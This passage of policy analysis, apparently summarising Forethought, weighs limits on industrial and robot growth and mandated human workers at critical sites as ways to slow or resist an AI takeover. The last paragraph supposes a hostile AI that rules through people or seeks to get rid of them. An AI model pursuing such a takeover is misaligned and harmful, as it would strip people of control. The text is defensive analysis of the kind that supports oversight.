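Competition makes restraint harder still, and Forethought says it makes slow growth unstable. Suppose one country has a fifth of the world's industry and doubles it every year, while the rest of the world doubles its own every three years. After three years, that country has half of all industry. Governments might therefore abandon a limit once a rival ignored it. An agreement would need inspections good enough to convince each side that the others were complying.

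Requiring human workers only at critical sites would be much cheaper. Employing 250,000 people at $60,000 each would cost $15 billion a year, less than the price of one advanced chip factory. Workers who only followed instructions through an earpiece would add very little protection. They would need to understand the plant well enough to run or stop it without AI, and the law would have to protect them if they refused an order.

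Neither policy would prevent a takeover by an AI that ruled through people, because such an AI would already have workers. But the policies could make it harder for an AI to get rid of people, and give people more time to discover a hostile one. If the world were making 500,000 capable robots a year, and a limit made production double every two years instead of every year, production would reach 100 million a year after about 15 years instead of about eight.
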